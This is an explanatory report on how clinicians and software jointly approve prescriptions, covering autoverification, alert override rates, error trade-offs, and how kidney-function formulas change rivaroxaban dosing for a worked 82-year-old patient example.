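# Human-AI Joint Approval of Clinical Prescribing Decisions

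## What it means for a clinician and an AI to approve a prescription together

In joint approval, a clinician and an AI system both assess a prescription before it takes effect. The clinician may be the doctor who writes it or the pharmacist who checks it. The AI system may be a set of fixed rules that compares a dose with a limit, or a language model, which is trained on text and can read a patient's record and write an assessment. Hospitals have long used rule-based systems as decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice or warnings. Many hospitals now also let software approve some orders without a pharmacist, so human involvement can range from a full review to an occasional audit.

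*Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care* (Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues, 2024), a review for the World Health Organization, pooled 100 studies and found preventable medication harm in 5% of patients. About 53% of that harm arose at the ordering or prescribing stage, according to the summary in QUAMED's *Raffaella's Literature Update*.

A second reader catches some of these errors even when the first reader had the same warnings. *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist* (Wilkes, Kalfsvel and colleagues, 2025) covers June 2021 at Erasmus MC, a teaching hospital in Rotterdam. Prescribers there receive alerts and may change the order or ignore the warning, and pharmacists later receive the same alerts. The pharmacists' check still found 448 prescribing errors. Of the 417 that the researchers could follow, staff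 resolved 392 within 24 hours, 326 of them with a pharmacist involved. More than half of the errors were duplicate therapy, which is often a modest problem, but the researchers rated 24 of the interventions as having major clinical impact and two as having prevented a death.

Helsinki University Hospital had a similar experience with an electronic record system it introduced between 2018 and 2021. Before the launch, staff discussed whether the system's decision support would replace pharmacists' medication reviews. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) reports that ordering errors increased and became more visible after the launch. Doctors and nurses then asked for more pharmacist checks, on both weekdays and weekends.

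### From the order to the patient

A doctor might order famotidine, a stomach-acid drug that leaves the body through the kidneys, for a hospital patient with poor kidney function. In *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs*, Sonoda (2025) counts the physician's order and the pharmacist's dose check as the two checkpoints before such a drug reaches the patient.

The doctor starts with a structured order form on a screen. As soon as the doctor picks a drug, software can draft the order by filling in a dose, frequency and duration that suit the patient's kidney function. It can also advise through an alert, a warning that appears while someone writes or checks a prescription. Proceeding against the alert is called an override. A stricter setting blocks the order until the doctor changes it.

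The signed order then joins a pharmacist's queue. The pharmacist checks whether the dose, route, frequency and duration suit the patient, given their kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other drugs. Ojha, Anderson and colleagues report in *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system* that in April 2022, Mayo Clinic pharmacists took a median of 10 seconds per order for ten common drugs. Software can advise the pharmacist with further alerts. It can also approve the order in the pharmacist's place, which is called autoverification.

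In US hospitals, nurses cannot take routine drugs from the ward's automated dispensing cabinet until a pharmacist has verified the order, although urgent drugs such as antidotes are exempt. At the bedside, the nurse scans barcodes to confirm that the patient, drug, dose, time and route match the order, so the scan does not catch an order for too much famotidine. Shermock and colleagues call verification a crucial defence because the steps after it depend on a correct order. In most Finnish hospitals, by contrast, pharmacists verify only selected orders, on weekdays, and nurses can give the drug before verification. A pharmacist who finds an error afterwards can correct only the remaining doses.

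Autoverification has spread faster than the rules for it. The share of US hospitals that reported using an autoverification tool rose from 51.6% in 2016 to 73.4% in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification*, which covers a July 2025 paper by a working group of the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists. Those figures count hospitals that use the tool for some medications and don't measure how many orders skip the pharmacist. The working group describes a catch-22 in which regulators want experience with the practice before they accept it, but hospitals can't gain that experience without using it.

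The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals. Its *Medication Dispensing* guidance, last updated in August 2023, does not allow a hospital to autoverify a chosen list of drugs. A pharmacist must review all orders, with limited exceptions, such as when a delay could harm the patient or when a practitioner personally controls the ordering, preparation and administration of the drug, as in an emergency department. The commission renumbered its medication standards in January 2026, but its *Accreditation 360* (2025) training material describes the key concepts as unchanged.

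An outpatient renewal follows a shorter path. When a patient asks for more of a drug they already take, a clinician reviews the request and renews the prescription. Software can draft the renewal or warn the prescriber about it before it leaves the clinic, and in pilots now running in Utah, software can also approve it. The electronic prescription goes directly from the prescriber's record system to the pharmacy's system, a link that *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists* treats as the defining feature of e-prescribing. Alerts appear again while pharmacy staff review the fill. In the nine pharmacies that *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts* covers, they can appear during the pharmacist's clinical review or at final verification. The patient then takes the drug at home, without a nurse or a bedside scan.

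### Four ways to divide the work

In the most familiar division of roles, the AI advises and the clinician decides, but how binding the advice is depends on the software's settings. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, published by Tang, Zhang and colleagues in August 2026, studied rule-based software at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The hospital issued about 2.56 million prescriptions in 2024, and the software flagged 123,914 of them at three levels. A reminder let the doctor continue without any change, and only 0.99% of those prescriptions were stopped. A warning required the doctor to revise the prescription or write down a reason, and 54.2% were stopped. A mandatory flag required revision, and 96.91% were stopped. An "alert" can therefore be anything from advice the doctor may ignore to a veto held by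 the software. Because the hospital assigned different problems to different levels, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the level itself.

In another division of the work, the AI screens every order and sends the clinician only the ones it flags. Erasmus MC has a similar system, in which software checks each prescription, pharmacy technicians handle the alerts by protocol, and a pharmacist reviews the remaining ones. In the month that Wilkes and colleagues studied, pharmacists reviewed 1,914 of 145,574 prescriptions (1.3%), and nearly a quarter of those contained an error. The researchers looked for errors only among those 1,914, so the study gives no count of errors in the other 98.7%. The hospital relies on regular audits of the technicians' work to keep the risk of missed errors small.

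Software can also write the order and leave the clinician to sign it. Sonoda describes a system that filled in doses according to kidney function; prescribers accepted 42,670 of its 44,267 recommended orders, or 96%. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the drafts were good or the prescribers signed without reading them closely. Language models extend this division of work to more of the record. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that gathers earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off.

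In the last division, the AI acts and a clinician can veto the action or audit it later. Autoverification works this way at the pharmacist's checkpoint, and so do the Utah pilots once clinicians review only after the fact. The Shanghai system includes a limited form of this. When a doctor gives a reason for keeping a flagged prescription and a pharmacist is online, the pharmacist has 30 seconds to respond before the system issues the prescription. A pharmacist who is busy with another patient can therefore approve it by default. If the pharmacist refuses it, the doctor can reject the refusal and record a reason. Tang and colleagues report doctors' responses to only 220 refusals in the whole year, of which the doctors rejected 60.

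Joint approval in the strict sense requires two assessments of the same prescription before it takes effect. This test is more useful when applied to one checkpoint at a time. In a hospital, the prescriber has already assessed the order by writing it, so almost any arrangement would qualify if the test covered the whole process.

- Where the AI advises and the clinician decides, the arrangement qualifies, provided the software checks every order and the clinician makes a real decision.
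- Where the AI screens, only the flagged orders qualify. The rest have the software's approval alone at that checkpoint.
- Where the AI drafts, the arrangement qualifies if the clinician checks the draft against the patient. A signature on an unread draft is one assessment with two names on it.
- Where the AI acts, the arrangement fails the test unless a clinician actually looks before the patient gets the drug. An audit the following week is useful supervision, but it comes too late to be approval.

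People use the term loosely partly because one product can move between these arrangements during a single day. The Shanghai software gives advice at one level and blocks at another, and a pharmacist's review depends on who is online and how fast they answer. Formal scales do not settle what the term means either. Ye and colleagues sort medical language models into four levels by whether the model may give general information, organise records, recommend, or plan and act under supervision. Their top level still requires explicit human review of queued actions, so an AI that acts first and is audited later falls outside the scale. The levels also describe only what the software is permitted to do, so they cannot show whether the clinician read the order.

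### Missed problems and false stops

Any check on prescriptions can make two kinds of error. It can approve a flawed prescription (a missed problem, or false negative), or it can block or question a sound one (a false stop, or false positive). Sensitivity is the share of flawed prescriptions that the check flags, and specificity is the share of sound prescriptions that it lets through.

In the Mayo Clinic study, Ojha and colleagues wrote rules for ten common drugs, including acetaminophen, ondansetron and potassium chloride, and ran them in the background for several days in April 2022. Pharmacists reviewed the same 13,404 orders without seeing the software's results. The researchers treated the pharmacist's decision as correct, so they counted an order as flawed if the pharmacist rejected or changed it, or if someone discontinued it while it waited for verification.

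| | Flawed order | Sound order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged it | 166 | 5,745 (false stops) | 5,911 |
| Software passed it | 105 (missed problems) | 7,388 | 7,493 |
| Total | 271 | 13,133 | 13,404 |

Sensitivity is 166 ÷ 271, or 61.3%. Specificity is 7,388 ÷ 13,133, or 56.3%. (The original paper prints these two percentages under the opposite names, because it treats a passed order as the positive result.)

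The same table shows that 98.6% of the orders the software passed were sound. But 98.0% of all the orders were sound, so software that passed everything would have scored almost as well. When flawed orders are rare, the share of passed orders that are sound is a poor measure of the quality of the check, and it has to be reported alongside sensitivity. Rarity also lowers the share of flagged orders that are flawed. Here that share was only 2.8%, so a pharmacist would open about 36 flagged orders to find one that needed a change.

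These counts apply to one set of cautious rules from 2022. The team deliberately set them to pass fewer orders than a pharmacist would, which explains some of the false stops. The team found no significant safety concern among the 105 missed problems. Nearly half involved a change of schedule, and in 19 cases the software and the pharmacist both caught a duplicate but rejected different copies.

A deeper problem is that the comparison treats the pharmacist's decisions as correct. If a pharmacist missed a dangerous order in those 10 seconds, the table counts it as a false stop if the software flagged it, and as a sound order if the software missed it too. This kind of comparison can show how closely software agrees with pharmacists, but not whether it does better than they do.

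False stops and missed problems cause different kinds of harm. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* describes a child with a kidney disorder that drained potassium into the urine. The child's specialists had prescribed a high dose of potassium chloride to replace it, and the prescribing system raised a high-severity alert that the dose exceeded the maximum. The dose was right for this child, so this was a false stop, and a clinician had to spend time reviewing and justifying the order. A missed problem takes up no time when it happens, but clinicians may take the lack of an alert as confirmation that the prescription is safe. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or on its lack of an alert, when the system is wrong.

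## Why interactions and borderline kidney function are hard to judge

Counting missed problems and false stops requires knowing which prescriptions are flawed. A tenfold overdose is easy to classify, but classification is much harder when a patient's kidney function is close to a dosing threshold, or when two drugs interact and the patient has a reason to take both.

Suppose an 82-year-old woman weighs 58 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.05 mg/dL. She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause a stroke, and takes 20 mg a day of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, which slows clotting. A doctor then prescribes the antibiotic erythromycin. Too much rivaroxaban could make her bleed and too little could fail to prevent a stroke, so a checker cannot safely default to the lower dose.

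### How weak kidneys and a second drug raise the level

The body removes rivaroxaban by several routes. About a third of a dose leaves unchanged in the urine, and enzymes, mainly CYP3A4, break down much of the rest. A transporter called P-glycoprotein (P-gp) also pumps the drug out of cells in the gut wall and the kidney, which limits absorption and speeds removal. Poor kidney function slows removal through the urine. Erythromycin inhibits both CYP3A4 and P-gp, so the body breaks down the drug more slowly and pumps less of it out of cells.

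A patient's exposure to a drug is the absorbed dose divided by clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug per minute. Elimination routes such as the kidneys and liver work in parallel, so their clearances add up. Suppose the kidneys provide one third of a drug's clearance and the liver two thirds. Halving kidney clearance leaves 5/6 of the total and raises exposure by 20%. Halving liver clearance leaves 2/3 and raises exposure by 50%. Halving both leaves half the total and raises exposure by 100%, more than the 70% from adding the two separate increases. When one route slows down, a healthy one normally limits the rise in exposure, but a patient with both impaired may have no healthy route left.

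Measurements in people point the same way, though less neatly. The current US label for rivaroxaban, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (revised in March 2026), gives these increases in exposure compared with people whose kidneys work normally:

| Creatinine clearance | Kidney impairment alone | With erythromycin added |
|---|---|---|
| 50–79 mL/min | 44% | 76% |
| 30–49 mL/min | 52% | 99% |

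In healthy volunteers, erythromycin alone raised rivaroxaban exposure by 34%, according to the review *Drug-Drug Interactions Leading to Adverse Drug Reactions with Rivaroxaban*. Multiplying the separate effects predicts increases of 93% and 104%. The measured 99% is close to the predicted 104%, but the measured 76% is closer to the result of adding the effects. The comparison is rough because the figures come from single-dose studies in different groups of people.

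Other estimates differ more. A computer model cited in *Rivaroxaban-Induced Hemorrhage Associated with ABCB1 Genetic Defect* predicted a 2.5- to 3-fold exposure in older people with both problems. *Population pharmacokinetic analysis of rivaroxaban in healthy volunteers and patients*, a Chinese modelling study, estimated that mild kidney impairment alone increases exposure by 11%, a quarter of the label's figure. *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient* (Sorce, Ciuppa and colleagues, 2026) adds that kidney failure changes enzymes and transporters, so an interaction measured in healthy people may be larger or smaller in patients with kidney failure.

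### Two formulas for the same kidneys

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys filter out, so a high blood level suggests poor filtration. Clinicians rarely measure filtration directly. They put the creatinine result into a formula, and the Cockcroft-Gault formula of 1976 estimates creatinine clearance (CrCl) in mL/min:

CrCl = (140 − age) × weight × F ÷ (72 × SCr)

Age is in years and weight in kilograms. SCr is the serum creatinine concentration in mg/dL, and F is 0.85 for women and 1 for men. For the woman in the example, the formula gives 58 × 58 × 0.85 ÷ (72 × 1.05), or about 38 mL/min.

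Most laboratories report a different figure, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). The 2021 formula from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) is:

eGFR = 142 × min(SCr/κ, 1)^α × max(SCr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × S

Here κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men, and S is 1.012 for women and 1 for men. "Min" takes the smaller of the two numbers in brackets and "max" the larger. The woman's SCr/κ is 1.5, so the "min" term equals 1 and the formula becomes 142 × 1.5^(−1.200) × 0.9938^82 × 1.012. The result is about 53 mL/min per 1.73 m².

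That unit includes a body surface area because larger people generally filter more blood. Scaling results to 1.73 m² lets doctors compare patients and follow kidney disease over time, as the National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance* explains. But drug removal depends on the patient's actual filtration, so the foundation recommends reversing the scaling before choosing a dose, by multiplying the eGFR by the patient's own surface area and dividing by 1.73. Doctors who skip this step tend to overdose small patients and underdose large ones.

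If weight and creatinine stay the same, the Cockcroft-Gault estimate of kidney function falls by 30% between the ages of 57 and 82, while the CKD-EPI estimate falls by 14%. The Cockcroft-Gault estimate also rises in direct proportion to weight, which CKD-EPI leaves out. An old, light patient therefore tends to get a lower estimate from Cockcroft-Gault.

The evidence behind both formulas is weak for a woman of 82. Cockcroft and Gault derived their formula from data on 249 white men and estimated the 15% reduction for women. It estimates creatinine clearance, which is higher than true filtration because the kidneys also secrete some creatinine. Laboratories have since standardised their creatinine tests, which lowered results by about 12% on average, so the formula now gives higher clearances than it did when companies studied many older drugs. CKD-EPI used data from about 8,200 patients and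 a better measure of filtration, but the National Kidney Foundation reports that only 12.4% of them were over 65. Frail patients have little muscle and make little creatinine, so any formula based on creatinine can overstate their kidney function. Cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle, may help, but Sorce and colleagues describe its effect on anticoagulant dosing as unknown.

### Checking the rivaroxaban and the erythromycin

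For atrial fibrillation, the US label sets the dose at 20 mg once a day when creatinine clearance is above 50 mL/min and 15 mg when it is 50 or below. It specifies the patient's actual weight for the calculation. Applying that threshold to other estimates gives different doses for the same woman:

| Estimate | Result | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Cockcroft-Gault, actual weight | 38 mL/min | 15 mg |
| 2021 CKD-EPI, as a laboratory reports it | 53 mL/min per 1.73 m² | 20 mg |
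| 2021 CKD-EPI, converted for a height of 160 cm | 49 mL/min | 15 mg |
| 2021 CKD-EPI, converted for a height of 170 cm | 51 mL/min | 20 mg |
| 2009 CKD-EPI, as a laboratory reports it | 49 mL/min per 1.73 m² | 15 mg |

Only the Cockcroft-Gault row follows the label, so on a strict reading her current 20 mg dose is too high. But in June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) published a consensus in which five US pharmacy organisations backed the 2021 CKD-EPI formula, converted for body surface area, as the preferred creatinine-based estimate for medication decisions. Under that policy her dose depends on her height, which many prescription checks would leave out. The drug-clearance studies the consensus cites are of injected antibiotics such as vancomycin, so they offer little direct support for changing anticoagulant doses.

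The UK medicines regulator, by contrast, advises using creatinine clearance for every dose adjustment of direct-acting oral anticoagulants, according to *Safety of direct-acting oral anticoagulant (DOAC) prescribing*, a study of English health records. The study also found that records included creatinine clearance less often than eGFR. Software that takes whichever kidney figure is in the record will therefore often use the one that the label does not. Where an older label and a newer formula lead to different doses, the University of Minnesota College of Pharmacy's *Shifting Paradigms in Kidney Function Assessment for Medication Dosing* (2026) leaves the choice to the pharmacist's clinical judgment.

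The correct dose also depends on the reason for treatment. If the woman were taking rivaroxaban for a clot in her leg, her dose under the US label would be 20 mg after the first three weeks, even with a clearance of 38. A checker who sees the drug and the blood test but not the diagnosis cannot tell which dosing rule applies.

The erythromycin is a separate problem because the FDA label advises against combining it with rivaroxaban in patients with a creatinine clearance from 15 to just under 80 mL/min "unless the potential benefit justifies the potential risk". Both 38 and 53 fall in that range, so the warning applies whichever formula the checker uses. The label gives no reduced dose for the combination and no criteria for deciding when the benefit is large enough. Pausing rivaroxaban during the antibiotic course is also risky, because stopping it early without another anticoagulant raises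 the risk of clots.

A different antibiotic may be the best answer, but the rivaroxaban label can also mislead a checker about the choice of antibiotic. It requires no precautions for clarithromycin, a close relative of erythromycin, and sets no condition about kidney function. Yet clarithromycin raised rivaroxaban exposure in healthy volunteers by 54% in one study and 94% in another, compared with 34% for erythromycin. A checker who follows the label to the letter would question erythromycin and approve clarithromycin. Labels for similar drugs also handle the same interaction differently. European rules halve the dose of edoxaban, another anticoagulant, from 60 mg to 30 mg for patients taking erythromycin.

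### How often the formula changes the dose

The 2026 review by Sorce and colleagues includes a cohort of 910 patients with atrial fibrillation. Researchers compared each patient's dose under Cockcroft-Gault with the dose under two eGFR formulas, the older MDRD and an early version of CKD-EPI. The table gives the share of patients whose dose changed, with MDRD first and CKD-EPI second.

| Patients | Dabigatran | Rivaroxaban | Apixaban |
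|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cohort | 11.4% / 10.0% | 10.0% / 8.5% | 1.4% / 1.5% |
| Older patients | 18.3% / 15.1% | 16.2% / 13.2% | 2.1% / 1.9% |
| Clearance below 60 mL/min | 30.4% / 26.5% | 26.5% / 22.4% | 3.8% / 4.1% |

For dabigatran and rivaroxaban, the formula changed the dose in 13.2% to 30.4% of the older patients and those with a clearance below 60. None of these figures is based on the 2021 formula, so they indicate the scale of the problem but not the effect of switching now.

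Results elsewhere vary with the patients and the drug. *Comparison of Renal Function Estimation Formulae for Dosing Direct Oral Anticoagulants* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2019) found a mismatch for 17.8% of rivaroxaban patients and 1.1% of apixaban patients at a Korean hospital. *Choice of Renal Function Estimator Influences Adverse Outcomes with Dabigatran Etexilate* (Simpson, Reith and colleagues, 2018) covered 2,425 New Zealand patients. Among those aged 80 and over, the dose changed for 33.9%, usually upwards. Converting eGFR for body surface area reduced that to 21.7%.

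A change in kidney function category often doesn't change the dose. Cemin, Foco and colleagues (2020), in *Should We Continue Assessing Glomerular Filtration Rate with the Cockroft–Gault Formula*, found that switching to CKD-EPI moved 32.1% of 115 Italian patients into another category but changed the dose for only 8.7%. Counting category changes therefore overstates the dosing problem.

Apixaban is less affected because its main dose rule does not use either formula. For atrial fibrillation, a patient takes the lower dose if they meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. The woman in the example meets the age and weight criteria, so she would take the lower dose whichever kidney formula was used. European rules add a clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min as a separate reason to reduce the dose. Apixaban also depends least on the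 kidneys of the four drugs in the review, at about 27% of elimination, but Sorce and colleagues attribute its stability to the wording of the label. Under that wording, small differences near a cutoff can still change the dose. If she weighed 61 kg, she would meet only one criterion and her dose would double.

Disagreeing with Cockcroft-Gault also doesn't make a dose wrong. Amoey, Thranitz and colleagues (2022), in *Acute Stroke and Atrial Fibrillation*, measured creatinine clearance from urine collected from 481 stroke patients and compared the resulting rivaroxaban dose with the doses from CKD-EPI and Cockcroft-Gault. The CKD-EPI dose differed from the urine-based dose in 20% of patients and the Cockcroft-Gault dose in 23%, a gap small enough to be chance. Urine collections can go wrong too, but the result gives no reason to treat either formula as the truth.

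### Whether the choice of formula harms patients

Lee and colleagues make the best case that the choice of formula for estimating kidney function matters little. They followed 3,609 patients on the newer anticoagulants and 2,659 on the older drug warfarin. Patients on the newer drugs whose dose matched the label had fewer major bleeds than warfarin patients and a similar rate of clots, whichever formula the researchers used to decide whether the dose matched. They concluded that following a dosing scheme with known risks and benefits matters more than the formula behind it.

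That is reassuring about labelled dosing in general, but it is a weak test of the borderline cases. The formulas agreed for about 94% of patients, so the groups that Lee and colleagues compared were largely the same people. The informative patients are those for whom the formulas disagreed, and there were roughly 140 of them among the people who qualified for a reduced dose under Cockcroft-Gault. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in risk for this group, but acknowledge that it may have been too small to show one.

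Simpson and colleagues found that patients whose dabigatran dose was too high by Cockcroft-Gault had 2.32 times the rate of hospital admission for bleeding (95% CI 1.22 to 4.42). Doses too high by CKD-EPI showed no clear increase. But the Cockcroft-Gault group had only 85 patients, and patients on doses that were too low also bled more. A low dose is unlikely to cause extra bleeding, so doctors had probably given low doses to frailer patients. Similar differences between patients could have distorted the main result.

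For rivaroxaban, a US study in the Sorce review suggests the opposite risk. Among patients whose dose was correct by Cockcroft-Gault, clots were more common in the 49 for whom CKD-EPI would have given a different dose, usually a higher one. The odds were 2.83 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 7.79, so the true effect could be close to nothing. These studies can't settle which formula should govern the dose. Sorce and colleagues would keep Cockcroft-Gault for dosing until a study tests eGFR-based doses against patient outcomes. That seems safer for anticoagulants, because the large trials behind their labels used Cockcroft-Gault.

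### Old blood tests, missing drugs and conflicting databases

Every formula assumes a steady creatinine level. When the kidneys fail suddenly, creatinine takes time to build up, so the first results can make kidney function look far better than it is. During recovery, creatinine can be slow to fall, which makes kidney function look worse than it is. In the stroke study by Amoey and colleagues, average eGFR rose from 67 at admission to 71 at a second test, typically two to four days later, and they recommend a repeat test before dosing in any case. Even a small change could matter for the woman on rivaroxaban, because a rise in her creatinine from 1.05 to 1.11 mg/dL would take her reported eGFR below 50. If she needs an antibiotic because she is ill, feverish and drinking little, last month's blood test may not reflect her current kidney function.

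The medication list can be out of date as well. An interaction check compares only the drugs on the list, so it can miss erythromycin that a different clinic prescribed. It can also miss aspirin, ibuprofen and St John's wort, which patients can buy without a prescription. The US label for rivaroxaban warns that aspirin and drugs like ibuprofen add to the bleeding risk, and that St John's wort can lower the level of rivaroxaban. A drug that the patient stopped taking last week may also still be on the list and cause a false stop.

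Even with a perfect medication list, the result would depend on the interaction database. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) checked 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates against Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. The searches found 1,143 interacting drug pairs, but only 107 of them (9%) appeared in all three databases. The Swiss study *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (2024) found 13% agreement among three databases. Those databases differed mainly in how many interactions they listed and how serious they rated them, while their descriptions of how the interactions work were largely consistent.

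Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* notes that the British and French references cover only medicines licensed in their own countries, while Micromedex covers almost twice as many ingredients. A reference that lists the dangerous interactions also isn't worse for leaving out trivial ones. But when a hospital changes its database, its software may flag different orders even though its patients are the same.

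### What can count as the correct answer

An examiner using the US label would mark the woman's 20 mg of rivaroxaban as an error, but one using the June 2026 consensus would need to know her height before judging the dose. A checker could stop the erythromycin order, or approve it with a good reason, and stay within the label either way.

The formula behind the answer key can therefore make correct calculations count as errors. If the key used Cockcroft-Gault, software that applied CKD-EPI perfectly would have been marked wrong on the rivaroxaban dose for 22.4% of patients with a clearance below 60 in the 910-patient cohort. Software that applied Cockcroft-Gault perfectly would have failed on the same patients if the key used CKD-EPI. Agreement between a pharmacist and an AI system does not prove accuracy either, because if both rely on the laboratory's figure of 53, both will approve 20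 mg, contrary to the label.

Patient outcomes cannot show whether a single order was correct. In the Korean study, about 1.3% of patients on a labelled dose had a clot in a year, so most patients would be unharmed by a mistaken dose. Comparing outcomes across thousands of patients can show which dosing policy works better, but nobody has yet done this for these formulas. A panel of experts can judge individual cases, although its rulings will partly reflect which formula and database the members are used to.

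A fair test needs a standard fixed in advance: the label and its revision date, the kidney formula, the weight and height to use, the maximum age of the blood test and the interaction database. Researchers can then count departures from that standard as errors. Where accepted standards conflict, they need to report the cases separately, accept more than one answer and give credit for requesting more information. For this woman, a good reviewer might ask for a new creatinine measurement and the reason for choosing erythromycin before deciding. A test that allows only "approve" or "stop" could not score that request.

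## How software reviews a prescription

Software can check the 82-year-old woman's rivaroxaban prescription using fixed rules, a risk score learned from past prescriptions, or a language model. Rules are the oldest method, and most decision support still uses them.

### Rules and the alerts they produce

A kidney-dose alert needs only a few facts. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, describe one that ran in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals. When a prescriber ordered a drug, the software worked through four steps:

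1. It took the patient's age and weight from the record and the most recent creatinine result from the laboratory.
2. It calculated creatinine clearance with the Cockcroft-Gault formula.
3. If the result was below 50 mL/min, it looked for the drug in a table of medicines that leave the body through the kidneys or can damage them.
4. If it found the drug, it changed the default dose, the default frequency or the list of doses on the screen, and offered a link to alternatives.

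An expert panel had built the table for hospital wards about 15 years earlier. It covered roughly 356 medicines in three bands of kidney function. The outpatient clinics switched off alerts for the mildest band, 51 to 80 mL/min, so that doctors would see fewer unimportant ones.

A rule for rivaroxaban also needs the reason for treatment. The software would warn the prescriber and offer 15 mg if a patient with atrial fibrillation is prescribed 20 mg of rivaroxaban a day and has a creatinine clearance of 50 mL/min or below. The woman's clearance is 38, so she would trigger the warning. Anyone can read, dispute or correct such a rule. But it would not trigger a warning at a clearance of 51, even if the blood test is a month old.

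Alerts like these change prescriptions. Sonoda reports three comparisons, and the table shows the share of prescriptions that suited the patient's kidney function.

| Study | Setting | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chertow and colleagues, dose | Hospital | 67% | 54% |
| Chertow and colleagues, frequency | Hospital | 59% | 35% |
| Terrell and colleagues | Emergency department | 58% | 26% |
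| Awdishu and colleagues | Clinics and hospital | 55.6% | 21.5% |

Awdishu's figures come from 130 of 234 prescriptions with alerts and 52 of 242 without. Terrell's groups were much smaller, at 73 and 46. The rows are not comparable because Chertow's figures describe prescribing in general, while the other two studies count only prescriptions that met the conditions for an alert. In every row, though, at least a third of the prescriptions were still wrong with alerts on. The Boston clinics used a system developed from Chertow's, and Cho and colleagues say the original shortened hospital stays for patients with poor kidney function.

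*System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a more recent pilot by Smith, Lanham and colleagues. They tested alerts for the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban at Michigan Medicine, a large US health system, from August 2022 to April 2023. The alerts followed the drugs' US labels and used the Cockcroft-Gault equation to estimate kidney function. They appeared in 243 encounters with 134 prescribers, who changed the prescription in 83 of them (34.2%). The dose was too low in 172 encounters (71%), so the alerts mostly protected patients from clots. Only nine alerts concerned drug interactions.

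The pilot randomised prescribers between two versions of the alert, one of which offered a referral to a pharmacist. It had no group without alerts, so it can't show how many of the 83 changes the alerts caused.

A correct rule can give a wrong answer when the software can't read the whole prescription. The software could read only structured fields, such as the tablet strength that a doctor picks from a list. If the doctor then typed "take a half-tablet twice daily" as free text, the software calculated the wrong dose. Incomplete structured fields caused 16 false alerts (6.6%), and they can also make the software miss a real error. One prescriber also reported that an alert had miscalculated a patient's kidney function. The alert was correct, but it showed creatinine clearance while the rest of the record showed eGFR. The team added a note to explain the difference.

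### What an override rate means

Prescribers override most of the alerts they see. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates of 56.3% to 95.6% for drug interaction alerts and 74.4% to 97.1% for kidney alerts. In many of these studies, clinicians later judged whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. For kidney alerts, the review's text gives a range of 27% to 87.5%, but its table includes a study at 12%.

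Multiplying the override rate by the share of inappropriate overrides gives the number of bad overrides for every 100 alerts. Four studies in the review report both figures for kidney alerts:

| Study | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Bad overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 2016–17 | 97.1% | 87.5% | 12 |
| Intensive care, 2009–11 | 74.4% | 27.0% | 54 |
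| Outpatients, 2009–11 (Nanji) | 78.0% | 12.0% | 69 |
| Outpatients, 2009–11 (Cho) | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55 |

The unit with the highest override rate had by far the fewest bad overrides. A high rate alone doesn't show whether doctors are ignoring good advice or the software is giving poor advice. The figures in the last column are approximate because researchers usually judged only a sample of the overrides. They also depend on the criteria used to judge them. The two outpatient studies cover the same years and share researchers, yet the share of overrides judged acceptable was more than twice as high in one as in the other.

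Cho and colleagues examined 289 of the outpatient overrides in detail. Most of the appropriate overrides involved a temporary dip in kidney function or a value close to the threshold. Prescribers most often said that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and the reviewers accepted that reason about a third of the time. About 36% of overrides on renewals were appropriate, compared with about 5% on new prescriptions. Forty of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the kidney alerts and overrode 90.5% of them.

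One response is to interrupt doctors less often. In a study by Shah and colleagues, summarised by Sonoda, only high-severity alerts interrupted prescribers, and they accepted 67% of 5,182 alerts. Another is to send alerts to a pharmacist, who can discard the poor ones before calling the doctor. In a hospital study of metformin, a diabetes drug that can be dangerous when the kidneys fail, pharmacists and clinical pharmacologists checked each alert and asked for a change in 240 patients, and prescribers agreed in 191 of them. The tool can also be simple. Sonoda's own hospital printed a kidney-dosing check sheet for pharmacists whenever a doctor ordered one of four drugs, and dosing errors for those drugs fell from 26% to 3%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

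Software can also apply the same rule before the doctor chooses a dose. The 96% acceptance rate for Hirsch and colleagues' prefilled doses, mentioned earlier, isn't directly comparable with the much lower rates for alerts, because an alert appears only after a prescriber has chosen something that the software rejects. A prefilled dose appears on every order, including the many for which the doctor would have chosen the same dose anyway.

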